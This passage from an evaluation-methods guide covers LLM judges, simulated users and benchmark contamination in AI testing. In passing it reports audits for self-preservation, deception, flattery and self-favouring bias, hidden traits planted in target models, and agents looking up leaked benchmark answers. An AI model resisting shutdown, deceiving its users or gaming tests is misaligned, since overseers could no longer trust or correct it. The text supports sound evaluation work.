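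The method assumes that judges err independently once their γ and the targets' quality are taken into account, which is a serious weakness given the evidence on juries. If most of the judges like long answers, the targets that write long answers will get high quality scores. A judge that ignores length will then appear to disagree with the "true" ranking and lose weight. Xu and colleagues caution that γ doesn't measure objective correctness. Each judge also gets only one γ for all tasks, although Llama 3.3 70B judged preferences well and correctness poorly. The weighting helps find judges that are close to guessing, but it can't replace a check against human labels.

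### Fix the judge's version

A judge's error rates, corrections and weights are specific to one version of it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of switching to a newer version. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine-learning research, 220 for the Qwen and Gemma models and 300 for Mistral. Shifts in the average score are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

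| Change of version | Shift in the average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Proposal pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (possibly chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Newer judges were not reliably stricter, although people often assume they are. The Mistral update did the most damage, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read a few of its replies would probably have missed the problem. The same version worked normally on code reviews.

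Zhang and Yang propose testing the new version with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality before it scores anything that matters. If only the level of the scores has moved, they recommend converting the old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, they recommend rescoring the old items. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the new version is unfit for the task. They set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, but the thresholds then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

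Conversion is risky because it corrects only the average score. The researchers class the Qwen update as mainly a shift in the overall score level, yet more than a third of its top 30% changed. Some of those changes would have happened with the old version too. For a ranking or a pass rate, rescoring the saved answers is safer and usually affordable.

A provider can also change a judge without announcing it. If a chatbot's weekly test scores then fall, the evaluator can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this with an anchor set, a group of human-labeled answers that the current judge keeps rescoring. The answers stay the same, so if their scores change, the judge must have changed.

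Checking the anchors repeatedly with an ordinary significance test causes false alarms, because every check is another chance of a fluke. In Li's simulations, this raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a test that works like a series of fair bets that the judge has drifted, starting with a stake of 1. If there is no drift, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, the test detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the chatbot.

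To keep results comparable over the years, an evaluator should record the exact version of the judge, because a general name such as "latest" can point to a different model next month. The evaluator should also record the date, the judging framework, the temperature and the reasoning setting. An evaluator who keeps a copy of an open model's weights never has to change judges. The provider of a hosted model decides when to withdraw it, so an evaluator who uses one should save every answer and every raw verdict from the start.

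When a provider announces that it will retire the judge, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Compare the two judges on saved answers, as after any upgrade, and include the anchor set and some answers from the newest targets.
2. Estimate the new judge's error rates from the human labels. The labels remain valid, because they describe the answers and not the judge.
3. Rescore the old answers of every target that will appear in a future comparison.
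4. Publish the old and new scores side by side for at least one round, and never put scores from different judges in the same ranking.

The third step is still possible after the old judge is gone, as long as the answers were saved. Without them, the old figures can't be compared with new ones, and the evaluator has to test the old targets again or start a new series.

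## Vary the models that write the scenarios and play the user

Calibrating the judge improves only the last step of an evaluation. In a test like the flattery example, language models also write the scenarios and play the user, and both affect the target's responses. Testing their influence takes more work than swapping the judge, because a new simulated user sends different messages and the target has to generate new responses.

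### How Bloom divides the work

Bloom, the tool from Gupta and colleagues, runs in four stages. In the first, a model reads the description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour comes about. The scenario writer, the simulated user and the judge then work in turn, as in the flattery example. The simulated user also makes up the results of any tools the target calls. After the judging, another model summarises the whole set.

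The researchers used Claude Opus 4.1 in every stage of their main comparison of 16 targets. In separate experiments, they tried other models in one role at a time.

### A framework can suit one judge better than another

The correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts belongs to Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. To get a rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation r, an evaluator can convert it with Fisher's formula,

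z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. With n = 40, the interval is 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. These overlap, so the lead of Opus 4.1 is uncertain. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, which leaves three or four for each, far too few to show whether a judge is reliable on flattery in particular.

Gupta and colleagues had refined Bloom's prompts in response to the Claude models' mistakes, and they suggest this as one reason why those models did best. A prompt that prevents one model's mistakes may not prevent another's. The experiment therefore compares judges inside a framework fitted to Claude, and GPT-5 might have done better with a prompt refined for it. Anyone who puts a new model into an old framework has the same problem. Refining the prompt for each judge would make the comparison fairer,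 but the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of the model.

The judges also differed in consistency. Each judge scored the same 50 transcripts five times for each of three behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 often did, especially when it judged self-preservation (resisting shutdown or modification) and unfaithful reasoning. GPT-5's scores varied more on transcripts with higher average scores. Bloom's cut-off of 7 is high on the scale, so whether a transcript counts towards the rate may depend on which of GPT-5's scores the evaluator happened to get.

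### The scenario writer decides what the test covers

To compare scenario writers, Gupta and colleagues asked four models to each write 100 political questions meant to reveal political bias in a target model. Another model then classified the questions. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote many more Democratic-leaning questions than the other models, and Kimi K2 wrote more conservative-leaning ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy.

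The researchers did not ask a target model these questions, so the effect on a measured bias rate is unknown. An invented example shows how large it could be. Target P gives biased answers to 40% of slanted questions and 5% of neutral ones, while target Q gives biased answers to 20% of slanted questions and 10% of neutral ones.

| Share of slanted questions | Bias rate of P | Bias rate of Q |
|---|---|---|
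| 10% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 60% | 26% | 16% |

Q looks more biased with the first set of questions and P with the second, although neither target has changed and the judge makes no mistakes. An evaluator can prevent this reversal by fixing the mix in advance, for instance 20 questions of each slant, and having people check it.

Small changes to the writer's instructions also shifted the mix of questions. When given two example questions, one from each political side, the writer produced more slanted questions in both directions. When given web search, it produced mostly neutral policy questions. The Bloom report is inconsistent about the effect of the writer's reasoning effort. Its main text reports no meaningful effect, but its appendix says that switching off extended reasoning spread the questions almost evenly across the political spectrum.

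A model that writes the test may also do unusually well on it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Models had an advantage when they wrote the texts and when they graded the translations, and every model ranked itself first when it did both. More varied source texts reduced the advantage but did not remove it.

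*RankJudge* (2026) found the same kind of advantage. Its targets were 21 judge models, which compared conversations written by a language model. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd place to 7th and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other ranks barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. So an evaluator who can't use several writers should at least choose one that isn't among the targets.

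### The simulated user changes what the target does

Gupta and colleagues tested simulated users on target models that had a hidden instruction to show a trait, such as becoming more and more cheerful as the conversation went on. Four models played the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three traits, and the researchers compared the target's scores with those of the same model without the instruction. For growing cheerfulness, the gap was about 6 points on the 10-point scale with three of the simulated users, but about 1 point with GPT-5. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 as the simulated user would have largely missed the trait.

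Claude Opus 4.1 was best at exposing the three traits, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the transcripts, which may have helped it. The researchers felt that GPT-5 is better at simulating technical settings such as coding.

In 2026 several teams reran τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench, with different simulated users. In these tests, the target is a customer service agent that talks to a simulated customer, follows company rules and changes records in a database. A program then checks the database's final state. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with four simulated users, and *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with seven. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, tested four targets, each with three generations of Claude Sonnet as the user.

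| Target | Tasks | Simulated users | Lowest and highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 115 in retail | 4 | 67.0% and 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 375 in four domains | 7 | 64.4% and 79.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Retail | 3 | 57.0% and 80.7% |

The last row shows the largest shift in the *Rufus-Air* data. Differences like these are as large as many gaps between competing models, and published scores often come from different simulated users. Two of the reports that *Rufus-Air* took comparison figures from did not say which model played the user. The first row's highest rate came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, and Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the model was more capable or because it had seen the public tasks in training.

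The full retail results show what happened to the ranking:

| Simulated user | Rufus-Air | Nemotron-3-Super | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 68.2% | 68.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 80.7% |

The report calls rankings "more stable" than scores and says that Rufus-Air always leads. But lower in the ranking, GLM-4.5-Air goes from 11.4 points behind INTELLECT-3 to 5 points ahead. With four conversations for each of 114 tasks, chance is very unlikely to explain a 16-point swing. The report also mentions that the leader on airline tasks changed when Sonnet 4.5 played the user, but the margin was half a point, or one conversation in 200.

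### Which simulated user comes closest to real people?

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones on 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty. They chose the tasks so that GPT-4o's success rate with a simulated user ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants, GPT-4o solved 45.2%. The rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This 11.2-point gap is wider than the gap between the four simulated users.

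The researchers also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where people got a solution 30.8% of the time and simulated users never did. Part of this gap is probably an artefact of how they chose those tasks. They called a task hardest if all five simulated runs had failed, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Simulated users would have done better on such tasks in a second round too.

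In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely complained about mistakes, which made the target's job easier. On an index of similarity to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 against one another. Much of that difference comes from style, such as politeness and wordiness. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the target's success rates with GPT-4o and with real users differed by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. With the newer GPT-5.1, the average difference was 17.2 points, so an evaluator can't assume that a more capable model makes a better simulated user.

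Checking whether the simulated user obeys its own instructions is faster than testing with people. Jain and Sandhu turned each task's instructions into a few yes-or-no criteria, for example that the user waits to be asked before giving a phone number, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked every conversation against them. In 24.4% of the conversations where the target succeeded, the user had failed at least one criterion. The most common failure was giving information too early. This hardly affected the success rate, but successful targets made about one fewer tool call, so they passed an easier test than the one the task's author had written.

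An agent's success rate can't show which model is a good simulated user. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 77.9% of tasks when Qwen3.6-35B played the user and 73.7% when Gemma-31B did, but Qwen followed all its rules in only 61.2% of conversations, compared with 84.5% for Gemma. Claude Opus 4.8, which checked whether the users followed their rules, also missed some violations. In the telecom tasks, it passed 23 of the 54 conversations in which a program found that the user had skipped a required action, on every criterion.

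*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the customer-service test, used a similar check to choose its simulated user. It tried three candidates with three targets, one of them deliberately weak, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for the simulated user's errors. It chose GLM-5.2, partly because GLM-5.2 made no fewer errors when the target was also GLM-5.2. With one target, though, GLM-5.2 made errors serious enough to affect the result in 23.9% of conversations.

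For an audit like Bloom's, realism matters less than whether the simulated user can bring out the behaviour. The resulting rate describes how the target responds to a determined questioner, which may not match the rate among ordinary users.

### Reasoning effort can reorder the targets

The same model can give different results with different settings. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly four Claude models favour themselves when they have to choose between options neutrally, and repeated the test at four levels of evaluator reasoning effort. To compare the four resulting rankings they used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For m rankings of n targets without ties,

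W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

S is the sum of the squared differences between each target's rank total and the average rank total. With four rankings of four targets, W = S/80.

The four rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.38. Random rankings would average 1/m, or 0.25 for m = 4 rankings, and would reach 0.38 or more about 21% of the time. The average Spearman correlation between two of the rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), was only 0.17. Rankings agreed better when the researchers varied the length of the conversation (W = 0.63) or the number of example transcripts (W = 0.66).

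The researchers also say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased target at every level of reasoning effort. That can't be true of all four levels, because W would then be at least 0.6, however the other three targets ranked. With only four targets, a few swaps between close scores can lower W a lot, so the result is a reason for caution about reasoning effort, not a measure of its typical effect.

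### Averaging over several models

A crossed design pairs every model in one role with every model in the others. A large example comes from Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, following a short "seed instruction" for each scenario. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it noted that using current AI systems as auditors limits what such tests can find.

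Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each runs all 181 seed instructions, which gives 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judge each transcript, producing 1,086 scores. These scores are not independent, because six come from each seed instruction.

Averaging reduces the influence of any one model, and a larger number of scenarios can't do the same job. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked this out for judges. Let σ²_T be the variance of the targets' true scores and σ²_TJ the variance that arises because judges differ about particular targets. Even with endlessly many items, the reliability of a comparison with k judges cannot exceed

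σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_TJ / k).

The formula doesn't include the number of items. For MT-Bench questions scored by current models, Anand put the limit at 0.80 with one judge, which implies a limit of about 0.89 with two. When the panel also included older and deliberately weak judges, the limit with one judge was only 0.60. The same reasoning applies to simulated users, although Anand did not test them.

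An average over auditors can also hide a serious weakness in a target. Suppose one auditor finds deception in 30% of conversations with target X and the other in 2%, while both find it in 16% of conversations with target Y. Both targets average 16%, but X has a serious weakness that only one auditor can expose. Petri 2.0 reports its main results only as averages over auditors and judges, so readers can't look for such cases or check whether Claude targets do better when Claude models audit or judge them. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because their absolute level depends on seed instructions that were chosen largely arbitrarily.

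With the results for every combination, an evaluator can calculate how much each role contributes. In the retail table from *Rufus-Air*, the averages for the three simulated users differ from the overall average by 9.94, 3.21 and 6.73 points. With four targets per user, the user's share of the sum of squares is

4 × (9.94² + 3.21² + 6.73²) = 618.

The total for all 12 scores is 887, so the simulated user accounts for 70% of the variation. The same calculation on the column averages gives the target's share. The remainder comes from chance and from some targets gaining more than others when the user changes.

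| Domain | Simulated user | Target | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Airline | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Telecom | 6% | 94% | under 1% |

In retail, the choice of user model mattered more than three times as much as the choice of target. As with a change of judge, however, changing the user can reorder the targets only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. These unequal shifts are part of the remainder, so the remainder should be small compared with the target's share. In telecom, the remainder was tiny and the order never changed. In retail, it was almost half as large as the target's share, and INTELLECT-3 ranked second with Claude Sonnet 4 as the user but last with the other two user models.

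### A plan for a small team

The judge is the first role to vary, because a second judge can score the saved transcripts. If the test is a conversation, the simulated user comes next, or first if a program checks the outcome instead of a judge, as in τ-bench. The model that writes the scenarios can come last, unless it or a closely related model is also being tested.

Before the main run, the team can plant a trait in one target and check that each candidate model for the user role elicits it. Fifty conversations with and without the trait would have been enough to reveal GPT-5's problem with growing cheerfulness. The team should also read some conversations to see whether the model playing the user follows its instructions.

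Testing every combination of two writers, two users and two judges is often too expensive, but rotating the models across scenarios gives much of the benefit. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) assigned five judges to scenarios in turn, so each judge scored a fifth of the material and the total number of verdicts was the same as with a single judge. On MT-Bench, using a single judge gave a different winner from the full panel in 51% of simulated repetitions, compared with 20% for rotating judges. Because the full panel was the standard of comparison, this test could not detect a bias that all five judges share.

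The same idea works for the models that write the scenarios and play the user. Suppose a team can run 100 conversations per target. Each of two writers supplies 50 scenarios, and each of two users plays 25 from each writer. All targets get the same assignments, and both judges read every transcript. The number of conversations is the same as with one writer and one user, but using two judges instead of one doubles the number of verdicts.

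The team can then compare target P's lead over target Q under each model. In this invented result, the average lead is 18 points:

| Role | Lead with first model | Lead with second model | Half the difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Simulated user | 34 | 2 | 256 |
| Judge | 19 | 17 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 261, and the simulated user accounts for 98% of it, though some of that could be chance. Each lead in the first two rows is based on 50 conversations per target, and with rates around 30%, two such leads can easily differ by 25 points by chance. The 32-point difference between the users is worth following up, but the 4-point difference between the writers is too small to distinguish from chance. The judges' leads are easier to compare because both judges read the same conversations.

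The next step would be to run P and Q again with the users swapped, so that both users have played every scenario. If the difference persists, adding a third user is more useful than adding another hundred scenarios. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the general rule that more data reduces random variation within a design, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the model, shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several choices. Otherwise the evaluator should report how much the result changes with that choice.

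Adding another model to play the user costs little. At August 2026 prices, Jain and Sandhu's seven simulated users cost between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation, and Gemma-31B, one of the most faithful, cost less than two cents. The target's replies and the judge's verdicts cost extra. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation warns that a full audit takes a few hours and costs a considerable amount, and suggests starting with a handful of seed instructions.

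Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the evaluator chooses a separate model for the scenario writer, the auditor, the target and the judge. The tool saves the scenarios as text files, so a team can edit them and can keep them fixed while changing only the auditor.

Some services store a model's reply and return it when the same request comes again. In Anand's study, this initially affected 99.8% of the repeated verdicts and made the judges look perfectly consistent. Before trusting any estimate of chance variation from repeated runs, the team should check that each run produced a new reply.

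## Check whether a public dataset has already been seen

Varying the judge, the simulated user and the scenario writer does not help if the target model's training data included the test. Developers train models on text from the web, where public test items and their answers are easy to find. Some models will have been trained on more of the items than others, or have memorized them better, so exposure can change a ranking as well as raise scores. Evaluators usually can't subtract the gain because they don't know its size.

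Few researchers dispute that test items end up in training data, but they disagree about how many points this adds to a model's score and whether the increase is roughly the same for every model. If it is, a public dataset inflates scores but still ranks models correctly.

### How a model can meet the test items

Removing the original dataset from the training data does not remove its copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets. Developers usually look for copies by matching text, for example by searching for runs of 13 words that also occur in a test item, but this misses reworded items.

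Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, for semantic duplicates, which are training items that look different from a test item but contain what a model needs to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because the exercises are elementary. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code contains such functions, and learning to write one from those examples is not cheating.

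Test items can also enter the training data later, when developers fine-tune a model on selected questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error.

If a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, the student may learn test questions that the teacher memorised. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) also mentions exposure through calls to a closed API, the interface outsiders use to reach a hosted model. Testing such a model sends the questions to its provider, which may keep them for training.

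Developers can overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its items. Bean and colleagues explain that when many people try to raise the same score, they keep the techniques that happen to suit that test. Searching the training data for benchmark items would not detect this kind of overfitting.

A model with web access can look up the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical exam questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older dataset, the agent opened a page that contained the answer. It got more than 95% of those questions right.

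The effect on a whole score is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and on those where its search results contained no suspicious site (20.8%), but the questions without a suspicious site may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, and those three can add at most 2 points to its score.

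Anthropic reports a smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved filter flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 flagged answers were still correct, and Anthropic lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.07%. These corrections understate the effect of unrestricted web access, because Anthropic was already blocking some leaks before it made them.

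The judge may also have been trained on the dataset. If it has memorized the reference answers, it will grade that dataset more accurately than new questions, so testing the judge on public data will overstate its accuracy. If a published answer is wrong, a judge that has memorized it may mark the target's correct answer as wrong.

### What exposure does to a score

Let a be a model's accuracy on items it has not seen, m its accuracy on items it has seen, and c the share of the test it has seen. Then

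score = a + c(m − a).

Suppose a model gets 60% of unseen items right (a = 0.60) and 95% of seen items right (m = 0.95), and has seen 30% of the test (c = 0.30). Its score is 0.60 + 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.705. A model that has seen none of the test and gets 66% right scores 4.5 points lower, even though it is 6 points better on unseen items. The exposed model scores higher whenever it has seen more than 0.06/0.35, or about 17%, of the test.

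Now suppose both models have seen 30% of the items and get 95% of those right. The better model scores 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.747 and stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 6 points to 4.2. Equal exposure preserves the order but multiplies every lead by 1 − c, which makes small differences harder to distinguish from chance variation.

Exposure to the test data can make a model's bad behaviour look rarer than it is. For example, a target that has learned the expected responses to a public set of flattery scenarios may flatter less in the test than it does with real users.

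The formula assumes that seen items are neither easier nor harder than the rest, and that seeing some items doesn't change accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues found a case where the second assumption fails. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Its accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, so they conclude that the model had become better at this test rather than at reasoning. The related benchmark was a poor control, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it and might not have shown a real improvement. But if they are right, even accuracy on items a model never saw can overstate its ability.

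### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For a real benchmark, c and m are usually unknown. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects, and became a standard way to report progress after OpenAI released it in August 2024. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests that the model cannot see. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) rates the contamination risk as high. Half of the problems date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from Django, a very popular project.

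OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons for dropping the benchmark that February. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the problem's ID, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, specific information each reply contained. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

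All three models reproduced details they are very unlikely to have guessed. GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence about not querying the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password, which was not in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file and function that contained it. Gemini 3 Flash received only an ID and returned details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

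These examples are strong evidence of exposure, but they don't show how many points exposure added. OpenAI did not publish how many of the problems each model knew, and nobody can observe what the same model would have scored without having seen them.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which a human programmer could also have read. The 6.2% comes closer than the earlier results to measuring the effect of exposure, but it isn't an estimate of that effect, because a model can guess some hidden requirements and exposure may also help with ordinary problems.

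The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description did not give. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

The engineers reviewed only difficult problems, so the 59.4% they found flawed amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%, after judging 14 of 40 unsolved problems to be invalid. A model that solved all but those 82 problems would score 83.6%, only slightly above the record of 80.9% at the time. The flaws make exposure matter more, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass tests that other models have no fair chance of passing. OpenAI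 recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of exposure.

### How many points exposure adds

Researchers can measure the effect by deliberately exposing a model to test items. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) did the same with MATH, a set of competition problems that the model must answer with a written solution. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) fine-tuned four already trained models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions.

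In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 programming tasks with four options each. A private table determined which option was right, so a model could know the answer only from training. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task.

| Study | Models | Exposure | Gain, original wording | Gain, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
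| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters | 4 copies | 15.6 points | – |
| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters | 144 copies | 43.3 points | – |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Up to 344 million parameters | Up to 10 copies | Almost none | None |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Up to 344 million parameters | About 100 copies | Jump to the ceiling | None |
| Opoku and Banahene | Four model families | Fine-tuning on the items | 25 points | 19 points |
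| Singh | 7 and 31 billion parameters | Answers repeated 32 times | 3.2 to 10.7 points | 3.2 to 10.3 points |

These gains correspond to m − a in the formula, and they vary widely. The 35 points in the invented example are possible, since Bordt and colleagues' largest model gained about 30 when it saw each question 12 times. But with Singh's largest effect, a model that had seen 30% of a test would gain only 3.2 points on its total score.

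The studies disagree about whether the gain from exposure persists when questions are reworded, which matters for detecting exposure. Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost the gain completely in the MATH experiment, while Opoku and Banahene's kept about three quarters of it and Singh's kept nearly all. A likely reason is that the models in the MATH experiment were too small to do mathematics. They solved almost none of the problems without exposure, so they could only reproduce memorized answers. A model that can already interpret the question can connect a reworded version to the answer it memorized. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

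The doses were also larger than a model would usually get by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic dose by mixing reworded MuSR items into fine-tuning data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common semantic duplicates are in real training data. Accuracy on other MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. But they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched, so the experiment is not evidence that published MuSR scores are inflated.

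### How to look for exposure

The most direct method is to search the training data for matching text, but this misses reworded items and flags harmless matches. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) searched a sample of web text for 13-word runs from benchmark items and found them for 2% to 3% of items. Most matches came from the pages the items were based on, such as WikiHow articles, and not from answer keys. The study's 4-billion-parameter model was no better at predicting the answers in years when more of the matching text appeared.

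An evaluator who can't see the training data can search the web for the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained both a good part of the question and the correct answer. They estimate that exposure added 3 to 5 points to accuracy, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, and did not measure the effect directly.

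Another test hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. A model that can work out the right answer still has no obvious way to work out the exact wording of a wrong one. Reddy M and Karmakar gave six models this test and a second one that hides a word in the question. On average they flagged 72.5% of the questions, five times as many as their web search had.

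Ordinary guessing probably accounts for much of the difference. The models restored the exact option only 14.2% of the time. The 72.5% figure also counts options that shared half their words with the original, and missing words that a good reader can often infer from the sentence. The researchers compared these results with random guessing, but a fairer comparison would have been the same test on questions that no model could have seen.

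DeepSeek-R1's results look like a parser fault. The model never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it had the highest share of partial matches, at 76.6%. It also answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers see this as an unusual form of memory, but a parser that could not handle the model's long replies would explain all of these figures.

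Asking a model to complete an item from memory, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's audit, can produce the clearest evidence that the model has seen it, since a long verbatim quotation is hard to explain otherwise. A failed attempt proves little, because the model may decline to recite the text or may remember the answer but not the question's wording.

A dataset's creator can make exposure easier to detect by putting a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, into every file. Developers can delete any document that contains the string, and an evaluator can check whether a model can complete it. Both uses fail when someone copies the questions without the string. OpenAI therefore recommends protecting datasets with a password as well.

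A model cannot have seen items written after its training ended, but it is hard to find suitable models for a comparison by date. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare models from before and after each benchmark's release. In data on 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. In data on 69 models, the few clean ones were among the weakest, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how the items were averaged. Newer models are both more capable and more exposed to the benchmarks, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

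Following one model over time avoids that problem. *What Improves During Pretraining?* found no improvement in its model's answers that coincided with the benchmarks' release. This is evidence against a large effect from exposure in this model, but the researchers warn that their text sample was too sparse to rule out exposure and that other models had different training data.

Recent items may also be copies of older ones, such as an exam question posted last week that first appeared ten years ago. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, test models on newly published text partly for this reason, but they caution that a recent publication date alone does not make a test set clean.

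### Compare public items with fresh ones

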